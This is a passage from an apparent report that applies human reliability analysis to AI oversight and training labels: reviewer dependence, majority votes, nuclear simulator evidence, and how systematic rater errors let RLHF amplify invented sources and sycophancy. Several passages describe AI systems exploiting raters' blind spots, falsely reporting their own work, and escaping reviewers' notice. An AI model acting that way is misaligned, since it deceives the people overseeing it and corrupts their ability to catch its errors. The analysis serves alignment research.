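N is the second reviewer's failure rate when working independently, and *a* is the degree of dependence. It is 0 at zero dependence, 1/20 at low, 1/7 at moderate, 1/2 at high and 1 at complete. With N at 0.27 for both reviewers, the results are:

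| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.27 | 0.073 |
| Low | 0.307 | 0.083 |
| Moderate | 0.374 | 0.101 |
| High | 0.635 | 0.171 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.27 |

At high dependence, the second reviewer catches only a little over a third of the damaging commands that the first one misses. Dependence matters more when the reviewers are good. If each missed only 1 damaging command in 1,000, two independent reviewers would both miss one in a million. Low dependence hardly changed the result when the chance of a miss was 0.27, but here it would make a miss by both reviewers about 50 times as likely.

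The analyst chooses the level by judging how closely the two tasks are related in time, place and purpose. The percentages assigned to the levels have little support. According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them once there were data, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

Yang and Park have started to collect those data. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor and counted how often someone who failed at one action also failed at a later one. In eight example pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" level. In both pairs that reached 100%, the two actions were on the same part of the display and the same page of the procedure.

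These estimates are very rough. Each comes from 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. All eight examples include at least one such double failure, which pushes the estimates up, since a pair that never failed together would have scored zero. The same person also performed both actions, and two people's failures may depend less on each other. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

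A company could estimate the dependence between its own reviewers by rearranging the same formula. Suppose the first reviewer misses 54 damaging commands. The second reviewer can see the first's decisions and misses 24 of those 54, or 44%. If the second misses 27% when working independently, then *a* is (24/54 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.24, which is between moderate and high dependence. The company would first have to find the 24 commands that both reviewers missed.

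Knowing how the first failure leads to the second helps reduce dependence. In a newer model from the NRC, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the next person. An "approved" label leads our second reviewer to expect that the command is safe, and hiding the label would remove that expectation. If both reviewers rely on the same misleading guide, hiding the label won't help, and the company has to correct the guide or give the second reviewer another source of information.

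The first reviewer may also become less careful because someone else will check. HEART has a condition for team members beyond those the task needs, and Bell and Williams raised its multiplier from 1.03 to 1.2 per extra person. The evidence is thin. It consists of two older studies and a newer one in which learner drivers were more likely to fail their test with another candidate in the car. If the effect did apply here, each reviewer's rate would rise from 0.27 to 0.32 and, at moderate dependence, the chance that both miss would rise from 0.10 to 0.14.

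### Majority votes

Developers who train on labels often have several annotators label each item and keep the majority answer. If there are two possible labels and each annotator independently makes an error 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%.

Annotators seldom err independently, since they often share guidelines, training or an AI assistant. A simple way to extend THERP's formula to a group is to assume that in a proportion *a* of cases all the annotators give the same answer, as if they were one person, and that otherwise they err independently. For two annotators, this is exactly the THERP equation. For larger groups, the majority is wrong this often:

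| Dependence | Three annotators | Five annotators | A very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Low | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Moderate | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| High | 6.4% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Complete | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At high dependence, adding annotators cannot bring the error rate below 5%. Going from three annotators to five lowers the error rate by one percentage point, while keeping three and reducing the dependence from high to moderate lowers it by 2.6 points. A developer in that position would do better to hide the AI assistant's suggestion from some of the annotators than to hire more people who can see it.

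Annotators can make the same errors even if the item is all they share. Suppose a threat uses slang that 60% of annotators would read as harmless. A majority vote of three annotators will be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five 68%. Voting helps only on items that most people get right. Even when the average error rate is low, there can be a group of items that most people get wrong, where extra votes make the wrong answer more likely and make it look more certain.

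The chance of failure also depends on how reviewers' votes are combined. If three independent reviewers each miss 27% of damaging commands, a majority vote would still approve 18% of them. Letting any one reviewer block a command would reduce that to 2%, but would also block more harmless commands. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of harmless commands, the group would block 14% of them when one veto is enough, compared with 0.7% under majority vote. A company that fears a single catastrophic command may accept the resulting delays. A majority vote is usually more sensible for training labels, where an error in either direction can do damage.

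### Inferring accuracy from agreement

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They applied their method to five anaesthetists' judgements of whether 45 patients were fit for an anaesthetic. Researchers have since used it widely on labels from online workers.

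The calculation starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It compares each annotator's labels with these answers to estimate how often that person confuses one category with another. It then uses those rates to work out new answers, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that one post in ten is a threat. Ann catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, while Ben and Cat each catch 60% and wrongly flag 5%. Ann marks a post as a threat and the other two mark it as safe. The probability that a post is a threat and gets these labels is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0152, and the probability that it is harmless and gets them is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0081. The post is therefore a threat with probability 0.0152 / (0.0152 + 0.0081), or about 65%, so the model labels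 it a threat even though the majority marked it as safe.

Dawid and Skene's model estimates human error probabilities for each labeler, with separate figures for missed threats and false alarms. HRA methods instead give one estimate for a type of task under certain conditions. But Dawid and Skene's model needs finished labels, so a developer can't use it while still designing the work. It also doesn't show whether a labeler is rushed, badly trained or using a poor interface.

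It also assumes that the annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. THERP calls this zero dependence and is careful not to assume it. Suppose Ben and Cat both start copying their labels from the same chatbot, which misses 40% of threats. They now agree on every post, so they win every majority vote. The calculation treats their answers as the truth, rates them both as perfect and counts Ann's label as an error whenever she correctly disagrees with them. Further rounds change nothing, because they produce the same answers.

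With only three annotators, the developer cannot detect less extreme cases of copying from the labels either. Three people choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of those patterns supply seven independent numbers. The model needs all seven to estimate how common threats are and two error rates for each person, so none are left to test whether the errors were independent. A fourth annotator would give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves some room for a test. The developer could check more directly by mixing in, unannounced, some posts whose correct labels are already known. On those posts, Ben and Cat would miss the same 40% of the threats, and Ann would catch nearly all of them.

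## How well the methods predict failures in nuclear simulators

Checking an estimate such as 0.27 requires watching people do the task, which nuclear researchers have done with reactor operators. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the first major test. Analysts predicted how often crews would fail in simulated accidents, and researchers compared the predictions with what 14 real crews did.

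The crews were licensed operators from a single plant, working in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. Each crew faced two types of accident, each in a basic and a complicated version. The researchers defined 15 *human failure events* within these accidents, most of them a crew's failure to complete a particular task in time. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions, using THERP, HEART, SPAR-H and other methods.

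The comparison was blind. The crews did not know which accidents were coming, and the simulator staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions. The assessors finished reviewing the predictions before they learned how the crews had done. But the analysts attended a workshop on the first type of accident before predicting the second, so by then they knew something about how these crews worked.

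### The same task with worse information

In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water runs through tubes in a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean water, and the crew has to work out which generator is leaking and shut it off. In the basic version, radiation alarms pointed to the leak. In the complicated version, a steam pipe broke at almost the same moment and the radiation readings failed, so the main clue was a rising water level in one generator. All 14 crews shut off the right generator in both versions, but one missed the time limit in the basic version and seven in the complicated one.

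The table gives the failures for each task that crews attempted under two sets of conditions.

| Task | Easier conditions | Harder conditions | What made it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 | No radiation readings |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 | Steam line already shut |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 | A pump fault |
| Block a leaking relief valve | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | Display showed the valve as closed |
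| Start emergency cooling before the generators boil dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Two of three level gauges wrong |

Under the easier conditions, the failure rates for these tasks were all between 0 and 7%. Missing or false readings raised the rate for three of them to between 50% and 100%. In one of those three tasks, the relief valve was leaking for every crew. Half the crews had a display that correctly showed it as open, and all of them blocked it within the five minutes allowed. The other half had a display that showed it as closed, and none of them blocked it in time. A person supervising a coding agent would be in a similar position if the agent falsely reported that it had backed up the data.

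Complications did not always cause failures. While cooling the reactor in the basic version, four crews set off an automatic system that shut the steam lines. In the complicated version the lines were already shut, so nobody could make that error.

These percentages are not estimates of how often crews fail in real accidents. The researchers made some scenarios very hard on purpose and based some time limits on what instructors expected. Each crew also had only three people, fewer than the plant would use in an emergency.

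A crew can count as a success in the HEP without having performed well. In the last row of the table, the plant had lost the water supply to its steam generators. The written procedure told crews to start emergency cooling when the level in two of the three generators fell below 12%, but two faulty gauges never went that low. Three crews still started cooling in time and were counted as successes. Two of them did so because they had caused the reactor's pressure to rise too high. The third noticed the faulty gauges but then waited, and had time to spare only because an earlier step had gone slowly. An expert rated its performance 1 out of 5.

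### What the analysts predicted

The teams all worked from the same detailed descriptions, but their predictions varied widely. After the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each event, the rest still differed by up to about a hundredfold for the leaking generator and about tenfold for the lost water supply.

Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest events. One team used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, and estimated a 0.025 chance that a crew would fail to block the relief valve when the display showed it as closed. All seven crews failed. Another team, using ASEP with parts of THERP, estimated a 0.02 chance that a crew would fail to isolate the generator without radiation readings, and half the crews failed. Both teams had assumed that a crew no longer needed to diagnose anything once it was following the right procedure, but the crews had to keep interpreting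 the plant's condition as they worked through the steps, especially where the procedure did not fit the situation.

No method gave consistently high or consistently low estimates of the chance of failure. A method that gave one of the highest estimates for one event might give one of the lowest for the next. The NRC therefore warned against assuming that any particular method will overestimate the chance of failure. Regulators often make this assumption when they use a simple method for a first screening.

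The analysts were too pessimistic about recovery. The seven crews that started emergency cooling too late had another 25 minutes before the reactor core was expected to be damaged. Most teams used THERP's dependence model, in which a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. The team using ASEP put the chance of a second failure at 0.312, but all seven crews succeeded. By then the fault was easier to spot because the faulty gauges were showing flat lines at different levels, and the crews no longer had a competing task. Seven crews in one scenario cannot refute the model, but they do show that it leaves out what people learn after a first failure, which affects how likely they are to fail again.

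The experiment could not test small probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 13%. Boring's typical HEPs for skilled actions, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, lie inside that range. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 1,000.

### Differences between analysts

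In the Halden study, only one team used each method except SPAR-H, so a poor prediction could be the fault of the method or of the people using it. Teams from the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory both used SPAR-H, but only the NRC team was too optimistic about the hard events.

Two choices explain much of the difference. The NRC team treated most events as action only, which in SPAR-H has a base error rate ten times lower than diagnosis. It also counted misleading instruments under "complexity", whereas the Idaho team counted them under "ergonomics", which can raise the estimate much more. The NRC team could cite the method's own guidance for both choices.

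The NRC then paid for a second study at a training simulator in an American plant, with several teams using each method. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) reports that the analysts could visit the plant and interview staff, which the Halden teams could not. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports that the results largely agreed with Halden's on the strengths and weaknesses of the methods. Because several teams used the same method, the study could separate the effects of the analyst from those of the method. It also identified parts of the methods that analysts apply differently.

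### Larger databases and variation within a category

Two programmes, SACADA in the United States and HuREX in South Korea, are now collecting simulator results on a larger scale. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2021) describes both. SACADA records whether a crew performed satisfactorily, what went wrong (a missed alarm, for example) and why. It also records conditions, such as whether information was missing, misleading or conflicting. HuREX sorts crews' unsafe acts into categories. With enough records, an analyst could estimate the error rate for a given task and conditions from counts instead of expert opinion.

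A category such as "misleading information" covers many different situations, and crews differ in how they share information and make decisions. Pooling all the records in a category gives an average that may look more certain than it is. Suppose crews attempt five tasks in one category 20 times each and fail 10 times in all. The pooled human error probability (HEP) is 0.10, with a 90% range of roughly 0.06 to 0.16. If all 10 failures came from one task, the HEP is 0.5 for that task and close to 0 for the other four, and the pooled range includes neither figure.

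Greco and colleagues propose a two-layer model of how failure probabilities vary within a category of tasks. Each task has its own failure probability, and each crew's probability varies around the task's. The model estimates both kinds of variation from simulator records, so an analyst gets a spread of probabilities for the category as well as an average. The method needs records that keep tasks and crews separate, so a labelling company that kept only its overall error rate could not use it.

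### Whether one probability can describe what people do

Some critics think HRA has a more basic problem than a shortage of data. In *Human Reliability Analysis* (2009), a review from a British project led by Simon French's business school, Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues object that HRA has historically treated people much like components. Unlike valves, people are affected by deadlines and by what their colleagues believe. At Chernobyl, pressure to finish an experiment on time led operators to weaken several safety barriers at once. At the Sellafield nuclear site in England, staff had signs of a leak for months but misread them, partly because they believed that such a modern plant would not leak. An analyst who judged the dependence between two tasks only by how close they are in time and place could miss these shared causes of error.

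Erik Hollnagel tried to build context into the calculation with his method, CREAM. The analyst first judges how much control people have over their situation, from "scrambled" to "strategic", and the error probability depends on that judgment. This did not solve the problem of measurement. Adhikari and colleagues cite a test by Bedford and Bayley in which the short and long versions of CREAM gave inconsistent answers for the same case. At Halden, the team using CREAM missed many of the factors that affected the crews.

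A defender of HRA could answer that an HEP always applies to stated conditions, so analysts should give each set of conditions its own figure. But analysts cannot list every set in advance, because people change their own conditions. Separate figures work for the relief valve, where two figures, one for each display, describe the results very well. At Halden, however, crews took different routes through the procedures and their early actions altered the state of the plant, so two crews in the same scenario could soon face different problems.

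The more common defence is that HRA is useful even if its probabilities are wrong. If it can show which tasks are most likely to fail and why, designers can improve those tasks first. Adhikari and colleagues agree, and suggest this may be where HRA does the most good. The NRC likewise considers the ranking of the estimates sufficient for many decisions.

The Halden researchers tested that defence by ranking the events by difficulty, using failures, near misses and the problems they saw on video. Some of the people who agreed on the ranking had already read the predictions, though the NRC states that the predictions did not influence the ranking. For the leaking generator, the teams' combined predictions put the four hardest events in the right order but hardly separated the five easier ones. For the lost water supply, the teams correctly expected more failures in the complicated version.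 They also expected late recovery to be harder than starting on time, but it was easier.

Individual teams did worse than the group. Many put the events in the wrong order, and some gave estimates for very easy and very hard events that differed by less than a factor of ten. The team using ASEP gave the same estimate, 0.025, to an event that all seven crews failed and to one that 2 of 14 crews failed. The defence therefore holds when a dozen or so teams combine their judgements to pick out the hardest tasks, but it is much weaker for one team's ranking, which is what most companies would have.

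The analysts' explanations of why crews would fail were more accurate than their probability estimates. In some methods, such as ATHEANA and MERMOS, the analyst describes how a crew could go wrong, and these descriptions often matched what the crews later did. The probabilities from these methods were no more accurate than those from other methods. Bye found that, whatever the method, teams that did not study the scenario in detail failed to see where the crews would struggle. Even with video of every run, the researchers found it hard to attribute a failure to a single cause. For instance, a procedure might be poor, but better training could have made up for it.

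The NRC recommends that analysts check their results by ranking their estimates and seeing whether the tasks they consider hardest have the highest ones. Several Halden teams did little or none of this checking. It would have helped the teams that described a serious difficulty and then gave it a low probability of failure, but not the team that used ASEP for the relief valve, because that team had not recognised how much the false display would matter.

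## Why some errors change a learned policy more than others

Two annotators with the same human error probability (HEP) can teach a system very different things. Training mostly averages out errors that are scattered at random, but the system can learn errors that all fall on one kind of item. An annotator with an HEP of 10% whose errors are random may therefore do less damage than one with an HEP of 1% whose errors are concentrated in this way.

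### Random errors weaken a preference

Suppose annotators compare two replies, and a share *p* of them think reply A is better. Each annotator also has a chance *e* of clicking the wrong button. The share of labels that favour A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Suppose 70% of people prefer A and 10% of clicks are wrong at random. Then 66% of the labels favour A, with 63% coming from A's supporters who click correctly and 3% from B's supporters who click A by accident. Random errors at rate *e* multiply the distance from 50% by (1 − 2*e*), so A stays ahead whenever *e* is below one half. When *e* is exactly one half, the labels split evenly regardless of what people prefer.

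Random errors make labeling more expensive because they shrink the preferred response's measured lead over the alternative. To detect the smaller lead with the same confidence, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, where e is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of clicks are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Neural networks that sort items into categories tolerate random errors in much the same way. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied errors that are equally likely to land on any wrong category in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. They proved that, with unlimited data, certain networks still reach the best possible accuracy if the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. The limit is 50% for two categories and 90% for ten.

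Neural networks can tolerate many random labelling errors even when the dataset is finite. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to read handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still read more than 90% of new digits correctly. To reach that accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50.

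### Systematic errors survive more data

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace how a systematic error would pass from annotators to the policy if prolonged strain led them to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply as a result. The overall preference for that reply rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would measure the 53% more precisely but would not remove the 3-point error.

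In the usual type of reward model, the gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one to the other. Here the gap is ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. When developers optimise the policy, the odds that it gives the comforting reply rise by a factor of exp(0.12β), where β measures how strongly they optimise for reward. With β at 4, a policy that used to give the comforting reply half the time would give it 62% of the time. A genuine 53% preference would have the same effect, because it would produce the same gap in scores.

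These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how strain affects preference labels, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who do a different job.

They also calculate how much information is lost when annotators work in teams that share conditions. If 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200, and the correlation between teammates' labels is 0.1, the labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The typical chance variation in a 50% preference then rises from 1.6 points to about 7. So a mood or misunderstanding that differs randomly from team to team can tilt a single dataset by more than the 3 points in the example.

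### A low error rate can hide a wrong lesson

Suppose annotators compare 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and one reply in each pair is clearly better. In 1,250 of the pairs, the chatbot cites a source it invented in one reply and admits that it doesn't know in the other. One group of annotators picks the wrong reply in a random 10% of all pairs. Another group makes no errors on the other pairs but picks the reply with the invented source 80% of the time, because it looks well researched.

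| | Random errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Overall HEP | 10% | 1% |
| Correct labels on ordinary pairs | 90% | 100% |
| Correct labels on invented-source pairs | 90% | 20% |
| Score of the honest reply minus score of the invented source | +2.2 | −1.4 |

The annotators with random errors make ten times as many errors as the other group, but a reward model trained on their labels still ranks every kind of reply correctly. A reward model trained on the other group's labels gives higher scores to replies with invented sources. A quality check on 100 random pairs would find about one error in that group's work, so the developer would probably be very pleased with it. A majority vote among three annotators from that group would raise the error rate on invented sources from 80% to 90%.

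The damage depends on whether the reward model can distinguish the rare pairs from the ordinary ones. If an invented source left no trace in the text that the model could detect, the 1,000 wrong labels would be only a little noise among 100,000. Errors that follow a recognisable pattern are therefore more harmful. The features that misled the annotators, such as neat formatting or a confident tone, are often ones that a model can detect too.

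### Optimisation can make a rare error common

Invented sources may be rare in the comparisons only because the chatbot seldom produces them. Once the reward model gives them higher scores, optimising the policy can make the chatbot produce them more often. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a policy with a reward model. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the same mathematics applies to any unwanted behaviour.

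In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, optimisation multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(βr), where *r* is the reply's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose that on questions it can't answer, the chatbot initially invents a source 1% of the time and admits ignorance otherwise. Annotators prefer the invented source by 80 to 20, so the odds of an invented source quadruple each time β goes up by 1.

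| Strength of optimisation (β) | Replies with an invented source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 72% |

Some developers leave the policy as it is, generate several replies to each question and return the one with the highest score, which has a similar effect. If 1% of replies contain invented sources and those replies always score highest, choosing the best of 100 would return one 63% of the time.

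A bad habit can also spread even when the reward model gives it a lower average score. Suppose every honest reply scores 1, while 99 out of 100 flattering replies score 0 and the last one scores 5. The average flattering reply then scores 0.05. With β at 1, optimisation makes flattery slightly rarer. With β at 2, it multiplies the original odds of flattery by about 30, and nearly all of the resulting flattery is the high-scoring kind. A developer who tested only the milder setting would conclude that the reward model discouraged flattery.

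Rewarding a behaviour multiplies the probability that the original policy gives it, so a reward can't increase a probability of zero. Shapira and colleagues note that a reward also has almost no effect on behaviour that the original policy almost never produces. Annotators' errors therefore matter most for behaviour that the policy already shows occasionally.

Optimisation also makes the remaining errors harder for people to catch, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research.

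A reviewer's miss rate can rise without any change in the reviewer. Suppose that of every 100 mistakes an AI makes, 90 are obvious and 10 are subtle, and that reviewers miss 5% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones, or 12.5% overall. Training the AI then removes nine-tenths of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones. The AI now makes only 19 mistakes where it used to make 100, but the reviewers miss 44% of them. A company that measured its reviewers' human error probability (HEP) before the AI's training would now have a badly outdated figure.

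Bowkis and colleagues expect some of an AI's mistakes to be unlike any that people make, so reviewers may not know to look for them. Their example is an agent that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They argue this without measurements of reviewers.

### Small errors in imitation add up

A policy that imitates a demonstrator can fail even if the demonstrator made no mistakes. Each action affects the next situation, so a robot that grips a cup slightly too high ends up carrying a tilted cup. A skilled demonstrator never tilted one, so the recordings contain no examples of how to handle it. The robot is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

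Suppose a robot's policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step of a 100-step task. If the robot recovers at the next step, it spends an average of 0.1 steps per task in error. If it never recovers, the average is 4.9 steps. For a 200-step task, the averages are 0.2 and 18.8. Doubling the length of the task therefore doubles the average time in error if the robot recovers immediately, but nearly quadruples it if the robot never recovers. For an error rate ε and a task of T steps, the average time in error is about εT with immediate recovery and about εT²/2 with none, as long as εT is small.

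Developers can reduce this problem by collecting corrections in the situations the policy itself gets into. They let the policy act, a person shows or records what it should have done at each point, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain. Roboticists call one version DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The new examples include tilted cups, so the policy learns to straighten them. If recovery takes three steps on average, the robot spends only about 0.3 steps of a 100-step task in error. The method cannot help with errors that nobody can undo, such as dropping the cup.

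Errors in these corrections may do more harm than errors in ordinary demonstrations, because there may be few other examples of how to recover from a given situation. The errors may also be more common, because the person is responding to odd situations they would never have created themselves. This requires what Rasmussen called knowledge-based work, and the person may have to do it quickly.

As with labels, a demonstrator's random errors tend to average out, but consistent ones do not. A worker whose hand shakes randomly to the left and right still teaches roughly the right path, while one who always knocks the cup against the shelf teaches the policy to do the same. Averaging can also produce an error that no demonstrator made. If half the workers steer around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a simple policy that learns the average movement will drive straight into it.

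### When silence counts as approval

If developers count a supervisor's silence as approval, and the supervisor misses a share *m* of some type of failure, then the same share of the labels for that failure mark it as acceptable. When *m* is above 50%, most of those labels are wrong, and the policy learns that the failure is acceptable.

The miss rate for each type of failure therefore matters more than the overall rate. We estimated that our reviewer of a coding agent's commands would miss 27% of the damaging ones. The other 73% would be labeled correctly, so the agent would still learn that damaging commands are bad. But that average could include one type of damaging command that the reviewer nearly always approves. If supervisors did as badly with an AI's false reports of its own work as the Halden crews did with the false valve display, every false report would enter the training data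 as approved.

A late intervention can mislabel actions too. If a safety driver takes the wheel two seconds after a car starts to drift, the record shows two seconds of approved drifting, followed by a correction. The car learns to return to its lane, but it also learns that starting to drift is acceptable.

How much evidence does silence provide? Suppose 2% of commands are damaging, and the reviewer misses 27% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones. The chance that an approved command is damaging is

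(0.02 × 0.27) / (0.02 × 0.27 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.006

The reviewer's approval has cut the risk from 2% to 0.6%. For a type of damage that the reviewer misses 80% of the time, approval would cut it only from 2% to 1.7%.

Developers can avoid some of these wrong labels by treating a supervisor's silence as missing information. They could train only on the corrections, so that a missed failure adds no label instead of a wrong one. They could also ask the supervisor to confirm a sample of actions, although a bored supervisor can click "confirm" without looking.

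### Can a network see through its raters' errors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky lists raters' errors among his reasons for thinking that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. He calls them "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that predicts raters' answers as accurately as possible must also predict their mistakes. A powerful system that maximises the predicted rating will then search for cases where people give high ratings by mistake, which Yudkowsky thinks would be fatal.

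In Zack Davis's dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players*, an optimist about AI tells a pessimist that networks can learn to read digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't then lead to slightly worse performance instead of death. Davis presents this as an open question, and the optimist admits that the digit results may not apply to future AI.

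How much an error changes a learned policy depends largely on whether the correct label is still the most common one. Rolnick and colleagues tested both random errors and biased ones, in which some wrong digits were more likely than others. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as common as the correct one. They did not test cases where a wrong label was more common than the correct one, as in the example of the invented sources. They also assumed that nobody chose the errors to do damage. Their networks only had to classify the digits they were given, whereas an optimised policy produces its own outputs and can move towards the ones that people misjudge.

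Davis's optimist therefore has to assume that people are right more often than wrong on every kind of item that matters. Yudkowsky's argument requires that people are usually wrong on some kinds, that the model can learn to recognise those kinds, and that optimisation is strong enough to steer the model towards them. Both could be right about different systems. With β at 1, the rate at which our chatbot invented sources rose from 1% to 4%, the small loss the optimist expects. With β at 4, the same labels raised it to 72%.

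In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth why it should be catastrophic for a reward model to be slightly off. Wentworth agrees that slight inaccuracy is harmless, but he thinks the model has to be roughly right everywhere, and that in many situations people's ratings are nowhere near what they want. For example, he spends 95% of a day at a theme park in queues, but the queues make up only about 30% of his memory of the day. A system trained on visitors' ratings afterwards would learn to give too little weight to queues, and asking more visitors would not help.

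Tyre replies that a huge and varied set of examples might still determine everything important about what people want. That is plausible if different kinds of examples have different errors, so that the correct pattern is the only one they share. But variety would not correct an error like misremembering queues, which affects nearly everyone's ratings. Even with such shared errors, Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires an AI powerful enough to exploit them on a deadly scale before anyone notices, and that cannot be established from the mathematics of labels.

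### Which questions the error rate is measured on

Hilton and Irving (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to design a training method that would work even if people are systematically wrong about some questions and nobody knows which ones. They assumed only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. This is an HRA-style assumption because it puts an upper limit on the error rate without specifying what causes the errors.

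Their method is a form of *debate*, in which two AI systems argue and a person settles the small questions that decide the argument. One AI, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may declare some of the person's answers wrong and replace them with his own, but for no more than a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters play ideally, Alice can win only when her argument would survive any set of human errors within that limit.

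Bob cannot list every question he objects to, because there are far too many. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. They would also test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't object too often.

It is hard to decide what "all questions" means. Hilton and Irving distinguish the natural distribution, the mix of questions people normally face, from the induced distribution, the mix that trained debaters end up asking. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions. If the debaters learn to steer towards those questions until they make up 60% of the induced distribution, people will be wrong at least 60% of the time. A human error probability (HEP) measured on natural questions would not reveal this. Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording what the debaters ask, but they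 may not know the natural one.

One reader asked how to measure ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers to check people against. Irving replied that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time could produce better answers to compare with, though developers would still need to know the distribution. Otherwise, they could set ε by trial and error, raising it until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little. He admitted that this was not a great option. It would show how many human errors the method can allow for while remaining useful, which may be fewer than people actually make.

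The reader also worried that Bob's allowance might be too generous. Any single argument depends on a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could use his 1% to overturn every answer Alice needs, and she might lose even when she is right. A smaller allowance would protect her, but it would also protect false arguments that rely on real human errors.

### Correcting for known error rates

If an analyst knows how often people miss faults and raise false alarms, simple algebra can correct an estimate based on their judgements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* sets out the method for people who check AI outputs. In terms of misses and false alarms, the formula is:

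true share of faults = (share flagged − F) / (1 − M − F)

Suppose a reviewer misses 27% of damaging commands (the miss rate, M) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate, F). If the reviewer flags 6% of all commands, the true share of damaging commands is (0.06 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.27 − 0.05), or about 1.5%, so most of the flagged commands were harmless.

When faults are rare, small errors in F change the estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were really 4%, the same calculation would give 2.9%, and if it were 6%, it would give zero. Reviewing more commands does not remove this uncertainty, because the analyst also has to estimate M and F from cases with known answers. If M and F add to 1, the reviewer flags sound and faulty commands at the same rate, and no correction is possible.

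The method also assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same on the test cases as in the real work. If the test cases are easier, M and the corrected share of faults will both be too low.

Developers who use people's labels to measure an AI judge's error rates must also assume that, among outputs that are equally right or wrong, the person's errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A person and an AI judge each accept 20% of the wrong ones, and neither rejects a correct one. If their errors are independent, the AI will accept 32 outputs that the person rejects, and the correction will recover the AI's 20% error rate on wrong outputs. But if the same 40 persuasive outputs fool them both, the AI will accept nothing that the person rejects, and the correction will give an error rate of zero.

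Correcting an estimate can improve what a model learns even if the developer doesn't know which labels are wrong. If the developer knows the error rate *e* on one kind of comparison, and errors are equally likely in both directions, rearranging the first formula gives the true preference: p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e). This works even when most of the labels are wrong. In the invented-source pairs, only 20% of labels favoured the honest reply and the error rate was 80%, so the true preference for the honest reply is (0.2 − 0.8) / (1 − 1.6), or 100%. A developer who knew only the overall HEP of 1% would adjust the 20% to 19%, and the reward model would still score replies with invented sources higher.

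## Training experiments with faulty labels, demonstrations and corrections

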